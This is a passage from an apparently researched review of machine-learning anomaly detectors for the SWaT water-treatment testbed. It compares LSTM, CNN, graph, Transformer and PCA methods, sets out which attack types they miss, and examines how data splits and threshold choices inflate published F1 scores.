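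Kravchik and Shabtai chose T and W by trying many combinations and keeping those with the best F1 on the attacks, so the settings were tuned on the test data. They count an attack as detected if an alarm overlaps with it or with a fixed period afterwards. Other papers use similar allowances. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019) accepts alarms up to 15 minutes after an attack and reports 29 attacks detected under this rule.

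The 2019 follow-up describes a version that a plant without any recorded attacks could use. This version divides each error by the largest error for that column in the training data, and again raises an alarm only if the result stays above a threshold for some time. The user decides how many false alarms are acceptable on normal data that the network was not trained on. A search then finds the lowest combination of threshold and waiting time that produces no more than that many.

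### The LSTM against convolutional networks in 2018

With the alarm rule fixed, Kravchik and Shabtai compared different networks. Their main alternative to the LSTM was the one-dimensional convolutional network (1D CNN). It slides filters, here only two readings wide, along the time axis and stacks several layers so that the later ones cover longer stretches. It carries no memory from one second to the next, so a graphics processor can work on all the positions in a window at once.

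The F1 scores in the table count whole attacks and are averages over five to ten runs.

| | 3-layer LSTM | 4-layer CNN | 8-layer CNN | 4-layer CNN + 3-layer LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time per epoch (s) | 2,350 | 64 | 88 | 214 |
| Test time (s) | 570 | 58 | 47 | 80 |
| Model size (KB) | 15,895 | 517 | 65,842 | 23,498 |
| F1, stage 3 | 0.787 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.956 |
| F1, stage 4 | 0.805 | 0.907 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
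| F1, stage 5 | 0.714 | 0.731 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| F1, whole plant | 0.626 | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.646 |

The four-layer CNN trained about 37 times faster than the LSTM, was about 30 times smaller and scored higher in every comparison. The absolute training times come from a 2018 workstation, but an LSTM must still process each window one step at a time, which is why it trains more slowly.

The network that combined convolutional layers with an LSTM scored highest in stages 3, 4 and 5 and lost its lead only on the whole plant, so the detection result is less clear-cut than the usual summary, "CNNs beat LSTMs". A stage can also have so few attacks (stage 2 has four) that one more or one fewer changes its score a good deal.

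The LSTM detected fewer attacks even though it was among the best forecasters. Its training error and that of one convolutional variant fell fastest, and its test error settled better than that of most of the pure CNNs. Copying the recent past, a weakness that TimesFM shows in an extreme form, may partly explain the weaker detection, though Kravchik and Shabtai don't test this.

They got their best overall result by training a separate four-layer CNN for each stage and pooling the alarms. F1 was 0.92, with no false alarms, compared with 0.69 for a network of the same depth trained on the whole plant. They suspect that their networks were too small to learn all the connections between stages and their delays. Training a separate network for each stage leaves out all of those connections, including the rule that starts pump P101 according to the level in stage 3.

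The gap is also uncertain because the preprint gives conflicting scores for the whole-plant model. The text lists the eight-layer version at 0.775 by attacks and 0.861 by seconds, but a table lists it at 0.861 by attacks and 0.766 by seconds. If the table is right, the gain from pooling over that version, scored by attacks, was about 0.06 rather than 0.15.

The number of attacks found also differs between the two versions. The preprint reports 32 of 36, but its recall of 0.853 corresponds to 29 of 34. The published version reports 31 attacks with three false alarms. These figures all support the claim that the method finds most SWaT attacks, but they are too inconsistent to rank it above another method that finds 30 or 33.

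### What has replaced the plain LSTM

Since then, researchers have tried most of the architectures popular elsewhere in machine learning. Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseNet++*, describe the progression from recurrent and convolutional networks to graph networks and Transformers. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, add two newer groups: state-space models such as Mamba, which process long sequences with relatively little computation, and methods guided by large language models.

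Graph networks model the connections between columns. The best known, GDN, learns which sensors are related and forecasts each one from its neighbours. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) extends this approach with several graphs for multi-stage processes, and *CAAD* (2026) is designed to learn which variables cause changes in which others. Transformers model time using attention, which lets every reading in the window draw directly on every other, without a memory to carry information from one second to the next. TranAD is the transformer that SWaT papers most often use for comparison.

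*PhaseNet++* splits each 60-reading window into frequencies and records the strength and timing of each. A graph network and a Transformer then process the result. The timing is useful because a pump and the flow meter behind it normally change with a constant delay, and an attack that replays old values for only one of them should disturb that delay.

Bommireddy and colleagues report an F1 of 0.91 but warn that it isn't comparable with other papers' scores, because they score whole windows rather than individual seconds. They also list 1,387,098 normal seconds, far more than SWaT's normal week contains. That total is exactly the sum of the two versions of the normal recording and the normal seconds from the attack period. The two versions are almost identical, so some normal windows in the test set may have copies in the training set. If so, the network would raise unrealistically few false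 alarms on them.

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) still includes an LSTM among the five networks it compares on SWaT as a basis for finding the cause of an alarm. A convolutional network designed for time series has an F1 of 0.975, a Transformer 0.959, the LSTM 0.948 and a plain autoencoder 0.934. The convolutional network also beat the LSTM in the 2018 result, but the scores here span only 0.04.

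### Comparison with simple methods

Most papers on new architectures compare them with other complex ones. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared new architectures with methods that take a few lines of code, chiefly principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which the 51 columns usually vary together. The detector then rebuilds each reading from the 30 most important directions and uses the remainder as the anomaly score. For example, if an open valve always goes with a high flow, an open valve without flow leaves a large remainder. This version scores each moment separately and does not use sequence.

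For each network, they also trained a linear model to reproduce its predictions. The SWaT scores below are calculated per reading.

| Detector | F1 | F1 of linear copy |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.833 | – |
| One graph layer and one LSTM layer | 0.829 | 0.794 |
| GDN | 0.810 | 0.808 |
| TranAD | 0.799 | 0.800 |
| One Transformer block | 0.787 | 0.772 |
| Overall size of the reading | 0.782 | – |
| Random guesses | 0.218 | – |

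PCA scores highest. The "overall size of the reading" is the square root of the sum of the squared scaled values. It involves no learning beyond the scaling, yet it scores within 0.02 of TranAD. The linear copies of GDN and TranAD do as well as the originals, so whatever else these networks learned did not help separate attacks from normal operation.

Earlier results also showed simpler methods performing about as well as neural networks. In 2017, the LSTM-based network of Inoue and colleagues reached 0.803 when scored second by second, and a one-class support vector machine, a much older method that draws a boundary around the normal data, reached 0.796. In their 2019 follow-up, Kravchik and Shabtai were surprised to find that PCA on single readings reached 0.817. Given seven consecutive readings, it reached 0.879, slightly better than their CNN. They suggest that many of the relations between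 SWaT's columns are linear.

The improvement from 0.817 to 0.879 is some evidence that sequence matters, even if a neural network isn't needed to exploit it. But scoring by the second understates the value of sequence information. Most of the attack seconds come from the long shutdown of pump P302, and a detector can do well on it by noticing an unusual combination of values, without knowing what came before. A frozen sensor or a valve that opens at the wrong point in the cycle tests sequence models much better, but such attacks contribute few seconds to the total.

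The same pattern appears outside SWaT. In *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection*, Alves, Martins and colleagues (2026) compared PCA with OmniAnomaly, a well-known recurrent model, on data from 28 computer servers, with 100 runs for each. PCA did about as well, and better under the stricter scoring method. According to *Disjoint or Overlapping?*, a form of PCA also performs best on TSB-AD, a large general benchmark. Pretrained models have not changed this pattern on SWaT so far. Uray and colleagues also fed TimesFM's internal representations to a standard outlier detector and got an F1 of 0.480, though they note that another group reports strong results with Chronos, another pretrained model.

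A small recurrent network does well when it is trained on labelled anomalies. Zhong and colleagues gave such examples to a simple LSTM that reads each window forwards and backwards, then tested it on anomalies that occurred later than those in training. Across five datasets, its average score was 39% higher than the average for complex models trained only on normal data. A plant with a record of past incidents may therefore gain more from labelling them than from a newer architecture. Few water plants have such a record for attacks, but many have one for breakdowns.

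### When the threshold comes from normal data

Sarfraz and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best F1 on the test data, as the papers they were checking had done. A plant can't do this, because it has to set the threshold before an attack. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds set from normal data alone.

They took the stored errors of five detectors and turned them into a single score, which works like the z in Kravchik and Shabtai's rule but also allows for errors that tend to occur together:

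score = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Here r is the list of errors at one moment, μ is their average in normal training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each error varies and how the errors vary together. They set the threshold so that 1% of the normal training seconds lay above it. If the plant had behaved the same way during the attack period, about 1% of the normal seconds in that period would also have set off an alarm.

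For GDN, TranAD and two other neural detectors, the figure was between 78% and 80%, so an operator would have had an alarm most of the time. Only GeCo, which derives a model of the process from normal data, stayed close to the target, at 1.3%.

Most of these detectors still separated attacks from normal operation. GDN scored a randomly chosen attack second higher than a randomly chosen normal second 81% of the time. The scores of normal seconds had risen so far that the old threshold was useless, but those of attack seconds were mostly higher still. Choosing the threshold on the test data hides this shift completely, which is one reason a published F1 of 0.8 is a poor guide to how the detector would behave in a control room.

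One remedy is to recalculate μ and Σ from recent data. Shi and colleagues did this every hour using a 12-hour stretch, pausing the updates when there were many alarms. On SWaT, this improved the separation for one of the five detectors and reduced it for the other four, most of all for GeCo. Such updates can also cause a long attack to be treated as normal, and SWaT's longest attack would fill most of a 12-hour stretch.

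A more accurate forecaster does not reliably improve detection. Shi and colleagues retrained GDN on additional normal data and reduced its prediction error in normal operation by 27%. Its average precision, a summary of precision over all possible thresholds, fell from 0.573 to 0.452 or rose to 0.593, depending on how they calculated the normal errors used for comparison.

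## Which attacks the detectors miss

The LSTM-based network that Inoue and colleagues tested in 2017 had an F1 of 0.803 but flagged nothing during 23 of the 36 attacks. They published its recall for every attack, which few later papers do. Koistinen and colleagues note that most studies of new models don't even give the number of attacks found.

### A probability for every second of the log

The network reads the log up to a given second and predicts the next entry, but it gives probabilities instead of single values. For each actuator, it gives a probability for every possible state. For each sensor, it gives a bell curve with a mean and a variance. The outlier factor measures how improbable the recorded entry was:

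outlier factor = −log P(entry | all earlier entries)

This works out as a sum with one term for each of the 51 columns:

outlier factor = Σ −log P(actuator's state) + Σ −log p(sensor's reading)

The network predicts the columns one at a time, actuators first, and each prediction also uses the recorded values of the earlier columns. When it predicts the flow behind a valve, its input therefore already includes whether the valve is open. The detector flags the entry if the sum exceeds a threshold.

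In a sum of negative natural-log likelihoods, a pump or valve state that the network considered 99% likely adds 0.01, and one it considered 0.1% likely adds 6.9. A sensor reading ten standard deviations from the predicted mean adds 50 more than a reading at the mean, so a badly wrong sensor reading can outweigh a very unlikely pump or valve state.

The one-class support vector machine (SVM) used for comparison takes only four seconds of data as input at a time. Inoue and colleagues tried 4,204 random combinations of its settings and kept the one that performed best on the attack data. They also scaled the attack data by its own mean and variance, because F1 was only 20–30% when they used the training data's mean and variance. A plant couldn't do this live, because it would first need data from the whole four-day attack period.

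| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-based network | 0.983 | 0.678 | 0.803 |
| One-class SVM | 0.925 | 0.699 | 0.796 |

The two rows aren't strictly comparable, because the network is scored per second and the SVM per four-second window. The SVM raised more false alarms, apparently when a sensor value changed abruptly for normal reasons. It trained in about 30 minutes, while the network took two weeks.

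As training went on, the network's error on the training data kept falling, but its F1 was almost at its best after the first pass through the data and at its worst after 10 to 30 passes. Inoue and colleagues also checked the network on the last day of normal operation, and the results suggested stopping after about 13 passes. At that point, the network did much worse on the attacks than the version they finally used, which was trained for 58 passes.

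### Found and missed, attack by attack

The network's recall of 0.678 comes mostly from attack 28, the long shutdown of pump P302. The network flagged roughly 37,000 attack seconds in total, and about 32,000 of them were in attack 28 (93.6% of that attack). Its recall on the other 35 attacks combined was about 0.25.

Inoue and colleagues conclude that the network usually detects a sensor reading held at an abnormal value, but misses wrong actuator movements and gradual changes. Sorting the attacks by what they altered gives a sharper division. In the table below, an attack counts as found if the detector flagged at least a tenth of it, and attacks that altered both a sensor and an actuator are listed under the sensor.

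| What the attack altered | Attacks | Found by LSTM | Found by SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, pressure or water-quality reading | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Tank level, held at a false value | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Tank level, drifting | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Valves or pumps only | 11 | 1 | 1 |

The network detected every attack that falsified a flow, pressure or water-quality reading, though it flagged only 12% of attack 19. It missed all 13 attacks on a tank level, including the ten that held the reading constant. The summary is therefore right about drifts and actuators but overstates how well the network detects constant readings.

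Attack 28 was the only valve or pump attack that either detector found, and both probably found it through its effects on flow. Both missed 6.4% of it, or about 36 minutes. In Koistinen and colleagues' 2026 test of a different network, the first alarm came 37 minutes after pump P302 stopped, and the early alarms pointed to flow and pressure sensors downstream, not to the pump. All three detectors may have reacted when the downstream stages began to run short of water.

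Both detectors had zero recall on the five attacks that failed to have their full intended effect (4, 13, 14, 24 and 29). These attacks altered only valves or pumps, so the log may contain little evidence of them. That explanation does not cover attacks 1, 2, 17, 34 and 35, on which both detectors also had zero recall.

### Why valves and tank levels are hard

A flow reading must be consistent with other values recorded in the same second. If it is zero while a pump is running and the valve behind the pump is open, the reading is wrong regardless of what happened earlier, and it stays wrong for as long as the attack lasts.

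The other columns constrain a tank level much less tightly. When the inlet valve is open, the level can be anywhere between the two marks, because it depends on all the water that has entered and left so far. To recognise a false level, a detector has to add up inflow and outflow over several minutes and compare the result with the reading.

Drifts are especially hard to detect for a model that predicts one second at a time. In the example tank, the level falls by 0.5 mm a second whenever the valve is shut. In attack 41, the LIT301 reading also fell by 0.5 mm a second, so every step could look like ordinary emptying.

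Attacks 7 and 32 pushed LIT301 above its usual range. The SVM flagged about 90% of each attack, but the LSTM flagged nothing. The LSTM may have missed them because forecasters tend to continue recent readings, so after several minutes of a high level it predicted more of the same. The SVM uses no more than four seconds of data, so it can keep flagging a high level however long it lasts.

Wrong actuator movements are hard to detect for a related reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives the inlet valve a 0.1% chance of opening in a particular second while the level is 650 mm. If an attacker opens it, the outlier factor rises by 6.9 in that second. A second later the log shows an open valve, the network assigns a high probability to it staying open, and the valve's contribution to the outlier factor falls almost to zero. Attack 1 held the inlet valve MV101 open for more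 than 15 minutes, but most of those seconds looked like a normal filling cycle.

An attack that prevents a movement leaves even less evidence. Attacks 14 and 17 both kept the backwash drain valve MV303 shut. That valve is normally shut except during backwash, so nothing is wrong until the program tries to open it, and the log doesn't record that command.

These attacks are closest to the controller's logic. To recognise that an inlet valve is wrongly open, a detector must know the two tank levels at which the program opens and closes it. A false level reading corrupts the value the program acts on, so the controller follows its rules correctly but responds to the wrong level. By contrast, a detector can find most of the twelve false flow, pressure and water-quality readings without learning any of the program's rules. Inoue and colleagues conclude that detecting abnormal actuator behaviour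 may require taking the controllers' logic into account, as methods that check control rules directly try to do.

### Three places where detection can fail

A detector can miss an attack even when its errors contain enough evidence to find it. Shi and colleagues studied this in August 2026 using stored errors from five detectors on three datasets: SWaT, the water-distribution testbed WADI, and HAI, which combines real control equipment with simulation. For each of the 15 detector-dataset pairs, they asked whether the description of normal errors was still valid, whether attacks stood out from normal operation, and whether the alarm rule made good use of the evidence.

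The first check divided the typical anomaly score in each hour of the test recording by the score expected in normal operation. A ratio near 1 means that the description still fits. On HAI, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.0 for all five detectors. On SWaT, it was 0.2 for GeCo, but 63 for NSIBF (a learned model of the plant combined with a statistical filter), 73 for FuSAGNet (a graph network), about 2,150 for TranAD and about 8,700 for GDN.

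The second check used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack second scores higher than a randomly chosen normal second, which is 0.5 for guessing. The SWaT results below also show how recall and the false-alarm rate (the share of normal seconds flagged) changed when the threshold was set using the preceding 12 hours of data instead of the original training data.

| Detector | AUC | Recall / false alarms, training threshold | Recall / false alarms, 12-hour threshold |
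|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 0.887 | 68.8% / 1.3% | 16.2% / 0.7% |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 | 94.6% / 79.2% | 19.5% / 2.0% |
| NSIBF | 0.836 | 94.1% / 80.3% | 71.1% / 3.3% |
| GDN | 0.814 | 93.3% / 79.6% | 16.4% / 10.4% |
| TranAD | 0.428 | 93.4% / 78.3% | 1.0% / 2.2% |

The five detectors fail in different ways. NSIBF's errors contained useful evidence of attacks, but the old threshold made poor use of it. A new threshold removed most of the false alarms and kept most of the recall. FuSAGNet also needed a new description of normal errors, which raised its AUC to 0.920. TranAD gave attack seconds lower scores on average than normal seconds, so no threshold could have fixed it. Attack 28 accounts for part of that weakness, and without it TranAD's AUC is 0.542.

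Attack 28 makes up about 70% of the attack seconds in this comparison, so the higher recalls, 68.8% for GeCo and 71.1% for NSIBF, could come largely from detecting that one attack. GeCo's recall probably fell to 16.2% under the 12-hour threshold because the 12 hours used to set the threshold came to include that attack.

Updating the description of normal errors only where the first check indicated it gave a mean AUC of 0.809 across all 15 combinations, compared with 0.751 for never updating and 0.759 for always updating. But this policy is retrospective because the check uses the whole test recording. Three of the 15 combinations were also used to help set the check's limits.

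Shi and colleagues report results for individual attacks only on HAI. GDN's overall AUC there was 0.890, but its AUC for the 50 individual attack intervals ranged from 0.247 to 0.999. GDN therefore generally gave at least one attack lower anomaly scores than normal operation, even on a dataset where all three checks gave fairly good results.

### The same attacks in 2026

Recent detectors still miss many of the attacks that the 2017 LSTM missed. Koistinen and colleagues provide the fullest evidence. Their graph network uses attention to learn which of the 51 columns influence each other. With the threshold that gave the best F1, it found 15 of the 36 attacks. An LSTM autoencoder found six, and a variational version, which encodes each window as a probability distribution, found five.

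Those two autoencoders still had F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.72, close to the graph network's 0.77. A detector that flagged only attack 28, for its full duration, would also score about 0.77.

Koistinen and colleagues then changed the alarm rule to react to sudden rises in the anomaly score, with a threshold set on normal data. With this rule, the graph network found 20 attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It missed 16, including attacks 1, 3, 4, 7, 13, 14, 16, 24, 25, 27, 29 and 31. The 2017 LSTM also had zero recall on these twelve. Six of the twelve altered only valves or pumps, and the other six involved a false tank level.

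The network raised alarms for several attacks that the LSTM had missed, but some of these detections are weak. The alarm for attack 17 came 18 seconds before the end of a 12-minute attack. For attack 2, which switched on the backup pump P102, the three columns that contributed most to the alarm all belonged to the backwash system. For the slow drift of attack 41, the alarm came about 38 minutes after the start, which is half an hour after the drift ended if *DAICS* is right that it lasted seven minutes. A rule that requires a sudden rise is poorly suited to detecting a drift.

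A second source of data helped more. Koistinen and colleagues trained a separate model on network traffic, including the contents of control messages, and it found 22 attacks. Together, the two models found 26 attacks and missed ten.

Zhou and colleagues provide less direct evidence from tests of nine learned detectors on SWaT. Measured per second, eight had a recall between 0.56 and 0.64, and the ninth flagged almost everything. A detector that caught all of attack 28 and no other attack would have a recall of 0.63. The eight may have missed parts of attack 28 and caught some others, but with recall this low they are unlikely to have performed well on the other attacks. Zhou and colleagues' own method, SRLR, reached 0.72.

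One result on slow drifts is much more favourable. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that a detector monitoring changes in the joint distribution of the readings detected attack 41 after 43.5 seconds. TranAD took 88 seconds and USAD, another neural detector, took 112.5. At half a millimetre a second, the reading would have drifted by about 22 mm, 44 mm and 56 mm respectively.

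These delays suggest that a drift can become visible well before it ends, but a short delay is impressive only if the detector raises few false alarms. TranAD had a 78% false-alarm rate in Shi and colleagues' test, so it would raise an alarm within moments of almost any attack starting, even if it had not responded to the attack. The paper calls attack 41 a multi-stage attack, but the published list describes a change to one sensor, LIT301.

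The data often contain evidence of tank-level attacks even when a detector raises no alarm. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* starts from a window already known to be anomalous and tries to identify the altered component. It replaces one column at a time with values from similar normal windows and measures how far the anomaly score falls. The better of the method's two versions ranked an altered component in its top three for nine of the 13 tank-level attacks, including attacks 7, 32 and 41, which the 2017 LSTM had missed completely.

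One version of the method succeeded on only four of the 11 attacks that targeted only valves or pumps, and the other succeeded on three. Both versions failed on attacks 13, 14 and 17, which held the backwash valves MV303 and MV304 shut, even though the method was given the times to check.

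## Splitting the recordings and choosing the threshold

Before researchers score a detector on SWaT, they decide which seconds of the recording it trains on and how high its anomaly score must be to raise an alarm. These two choices can change F1 more than a new architecture does. In five papers published in 2026, each paper's best F1 for a detector trained on SWaT ranges from about 0.51 to 0.98, although all five nominally use the same recording.

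### Three neighbouring seconds

The simplest way to split labelled data is to shuffle all the seconds, train on 70% of them and test on the rest. Suppose an attacker opens the example tank's inlet valve at the wrong point in its cycle. Three consecutive seconds of the attack, with invented values, might end up like this:

| Second | Level (mm) | Valve | Conductivity (µS/cm) | Label | Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
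| 1 | 650.0 | open | 212.41 | attack | training |
| 2 | 650.5 | open | 212.41 | attack | test |
| 3 | 651.0 | open | 212.42 | attack | training |

To classify second 2 correctly, a model only has to find the most similar training example and copy its label. The valve is also open at 650 mm during every normal filling, so the level and valve readings don't distinguish the attack. But conductivity drifts slowly, so a value of 212.41 may occur only around the time of this attack. The model can therefore learn when the attacks happened without learning what was wrong. In a random 70/30 split, 91% of test seconds have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data.

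Splitting the recording into contiguous blocks instead keeps the three seconds together. When the whole attack is in the test part, the model can't copy labels from neighbouring seconds in the training part.

*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) calls this problem adjacency leakage and distinguishes it from drift, the gradual change in the data over time. Shuffling the data hides both problems. Keeping blocks of time intact removes most of the leakage, and training only on data from before the test period also tests the model under drift.

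*AquaSense-ICS* (2026), which describes another water dataset, shows how large the combined effect can be. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had a class-averaged F1 of 0.976 with a random split and 0.341 with a chronological one. The chronological figure comes from a single run, and drift may account for some of the drop. But readings one or two seconds apart were almost identical, and a method that copies the labels of the five nearest examples scored 0.983 on an earlier version of the data.

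The effect isn't always this large. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared random and forward-in-time evaluation on 14 datasets with real timestamps, using training sets of equal size. Random splitting raised the AUC by only 0.023 on average. It probably inflates scores more on SWaT than on most datasets, because SWaT's tank and water-quality readings change very little from one second to the next.

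### Accuracies around 99%

Almendli and Bagherzadeh Mohasefi (2024), in *Anomaly detection system based on deep learning for cyber physical systems*, trained seven kinds of classifier on 70% of SWaT's 946,722 labelled seconds and tested them on the other 30%. The random forest was 99.98% accurate, and two deep networks were about 99% accurate. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 94% accurate, because less than 6% of the labelled seconds are attacks.

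Their F1 scores are also higher than they would be under the usual definition. In every row of their sensor-data results, recall equals accuracy, which happens when recall is averaged over both classes, weighted by class size. A detector that never raised an alarm would get an F1 of 0.91 with this averaging, instead of zero.

Almendli and Bagherzadeh Mohasefi don't say whether they shuffled the seconds before splitting them, but their results suggest that they did. Their random forest misclassified only about 59 of some 284,000 test seconds. Five SWaT attacks (4, 13, 14, 24 and 29) left little or no trace in the log, and each lasted at least 100 seconds, so a random 30% test set would include about 150 or more of their seconds. A model that classifies each second separately could hardly label most of these correctly unless it had trained on neighbouring seconds. The researchers cite rising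 test accuracy during training as evidence that their models did not overfit, but memorising the training data also raises test accuracy when neighbouring seconds fall in both sets.

A detector trained only on normal data has no attack labels to copy. Researchers usually train it on the week of normal operation and test it on the whole attack period, as Zhou and colleagues do. An F1 of 0.8 on this split is better evidence that a detector can find unfamiliar attacks than an accuracy of 99% on a random split.

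A random split can still make a normal-only detector look better than it is by reducing its false alarms. Ozbek and colleagues shuffled individual seconds for ten of their eleven detectors, then trained them on the normal seconds in the training part. They say they pooled the normal and attack files, but their counts of 395,298 normal and 54,621 attack seconds exactly match the attack period alone. If the counts are right, the ten detectors learned normal behaviour from the same days they were tested on. They would then have avoided the shift between the normal and attack periods that caused so many false alarms in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

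One of the ten detectors scores each second by its distance to the fifth-nearest of 50,000 training examples, chosen at random from the normal seconds. These make up about one in every eight normal seconds, so a normal test second typically has five training examples within 20 seconds of it. Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge that their random split can put adjacent seconds into different parts of the split.

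### What contiguous blocks leave unsolved

Sequence models add another source of leakage because their windows overlap. *ST-GAT* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, states that two windows of length T that start s steps apart share T − s readings. With 200-second windows that advance one second at a time, neighbouring windows share 199 readings. Shuffling the windows therefore puts the same readings into both training and test data, as does any window that crosses the boundary between two blocks. Ozbek and colleagues avoid this for their LSTM autoencoder by building its 30-reading windows separately for each block.

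Blocks can also be too short. *ShaTS* (2025), which introduces a method for explaining alarms, divides SWaT into segments of 1,000 readings and uses the last fifth of each for testing. Gaps of 50 readings keep training and test windows from overlapping. But attack 28 lasted more than nine hours and spans over 30 segments, so parts of it are in both the training and test data, and a supervised detector can still learn the attack in training and recognise it in the test.

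A single chronological split solves this problem, but the result then depends on where the data is split. Gümüş, Erten and Aydilek (2026), in *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches*, split SWaT chronologically into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The best of their five networks had an F1 of only 0.509, despite 94% accuracy.

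If they cut the full 11 days in these proportions, the test part would begin late on 31 December, and attack 28 would fall in the validation part. Their networks' test scores could then not have benefited from detecting the one attack that dominates most other SWaT scores. The published accuracies and F1 values fit this explanation. Together they imply that attacks made up only 3–8% of the test data, compared with 12% of the whole attack period.

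Ozbek and colleagues split the attack period in half for their LSTM autoencoder, choosing the threshold on the first half and testing on the second. The second half begins shortly after midnight on 31 December and contains all of attack 28. Their F1 of 0.881 therefore depends on that attack even more than SWaT scores usually do.

### Scaling with the test data's own statistics

Inoue and colleagues' support vector machine did well only when they scaled the attack data by its own mean and variance, probably because some sensors had shifted between the week of normal operation and the attack period. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) reports shifts of 18 standard deviations in SWaT's chemical sensors. Subtracting the attack period's mean removes any constant shift, but an operator wouldn't know that mean in advance.

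*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* instead leaves the chemical sensors out of training. An operator could do the same after noticing the shift, but would lose direct evidence of attacks that falsify those sensors.

Almendli and Bagherzadeh Mohasefi describe scaling the data before they describe the split, which suggests that they included the test data when calculating each column's minimum and maximum. This matters little after a random split, because both parts have nearly the same extremes, but much more when the test period differs from the training period. Ozbek and colleagues and *ST-GAT* both calculate the scaling from training data only.

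### What each threshold rule assumes

In a hypothetical example, a detector's scores on normal validation data rarely exceed 3. A technician then recalibrates a sensor, and normal scores rise to between 5 and 8, while attacks score between 10 and 20. If researchers choose the threshold after seeing the test data, they can set it at 9 and get a perfect F1. For the same detector and scores, a threshold set from the validation data would be about 3, and the alarm would sound continuously.

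Many papers report the F1 at whichever threshold works best on the test data. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) argues that this practice compares the quality of the scores themselves, unaffected by a poor rule for choosing the threshold. This is a reasonable way to compare two detectors in the same experiment. But an operator would need a labelled record of future attacks to choose the threshold this way, so the reported F1 is an upper limit on what a plant could expect.

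*Domain-Prior-Regularized Graph Modeling for Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports a "practical" F1, with the threshold set from training scores alone, beside the best F1 possible at any threshold. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) also uses the threshold that gives the best F1, and adds point adjustment, which counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any second of it. Koistinen and colleagues call their best-F1 threshold "unsupervised", although finding it requires attack labels.

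Other researchers, including Ozbek and colleagues, choose the threshold on a labelled validation part and keep it fixed for the test. To do this, an operator would need recordings of earlier attacks on the same plant. Ozbek and colleagues also split the data randomly, so their validation and test parts contain different seconds of the same attacks, and the threshold suits the test attacks better than it would suit new ones.

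To set a threshold from normal data, the operator needs only a recording without attacks. Bommireddy and colleagues use the 99th percentile of the scores on normal validation windows. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* similarly allows 1% false alarms on attack-free data. At one decision per second, 1% would mean 864 seconds of false alarms a day, provided the plant keeps behaving as it did during validation. Bommireddy and colleagues' detector flagged 5.3% of normal test windows, about five times the intended share.

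A stricter version sets the threshold at the highest score in the normal validation data. In the results that Bommireddy and colleagues reproduce from the original GDN paper, this threshold gave GDN, a graph network, a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.68. If attacks made up the usual 12% of the test data, GDN flagged less than 0.1% of normal seconds. With the 1% threshold that Shi and colleagues used, it flagged about 80% of them. Shi and colleagues also calculated the anomaly score differently, so the threshold may explain only part of this gap.

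Anomaly Transformer, another well-known detector, sets its threshold from a preset share of anomalies, so an operator would have to guess how much of the time the plant will be under attack.

Readers often can't tell which rule a study used. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of 18 earlier surveys, found that only two fully covered how researchers set thresholds, while eight did not cover it at all. The review recommends choosing the threshold on a separate validation segment that reflects normal variation, then fixing it before the final test.

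### The protocols behind the 2026 scores

The table lists the protocols behind some of the F1 values published for SWaT in 2026.

| Source and detector | F1 | Split | Threshold | Unit of scoring | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gümüş and colleagues, convolutional autoencoder | 0.509 | Chronological, 70/15/15 | From errors on the validation part | Not stated (input windows of 20 readings) | Not stated |
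| Ozbek and colleagues, ten detectors | 0.726–0.876 | Random single seconds, 70/15/15 | Tuned for F1 on labelled validation data | Single seconds | Every second |
| *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins* | 0.832 | Normal week for training, attack period for testing | 1% false alarms on attack-free data | Not stated (60-reading windows, updated at every reading) | Not stated |
| Ozbek and colleagues, LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | Contiguous blocks | Tuned for F1 on the first half of the attack period | Overlapping 30-reading windows | Every second |
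| Bommireddy and colleagues, *PhaseNet++* | 0.910 | Normal data 75/10/15, with all attack seconds added to the test part | 99th percentile of normal validation scores | Separate windows | Every second |
| *Conditional Attribution*, five networks | 0.926–0.975 | Normal data for training, test part not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Probably every ten seconds |

The sampling rate in the last row, one reading every ten seconds, is inferred from the paper's 49,500 time steps, which are exactly a tenth of the 495,000 seconds in the shorter version of the normal recording. At that rate, its 50-reading windows would cover more than eight minutes, whereas 60 readings taken every second cover only one minute. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* keeps one reading every five seconds, so rates vary even among papers that use the same release.

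F1 also depends on the share of attacks in the test data. Suppose a detector always catches 80% of attack seconds and flags 2% of normal ones. Its F1 would be 0.75 on the normal and attack periods combined, where attacks make up about 6% of the data, and 0.82 on the attack period alone. It would be 0.85 on Bommireddy and colleagues' test set, where attacks make up 21% of the windows.

The paper reports an F1 of 0.910, but the recall it reports for each class would give an F1 of about 0.87 on its test set of 2,080 normal and 546 attack windows. The window length is also unclear because the paper gives both 60 and 100 readings, though only 100 matches the number of windows.

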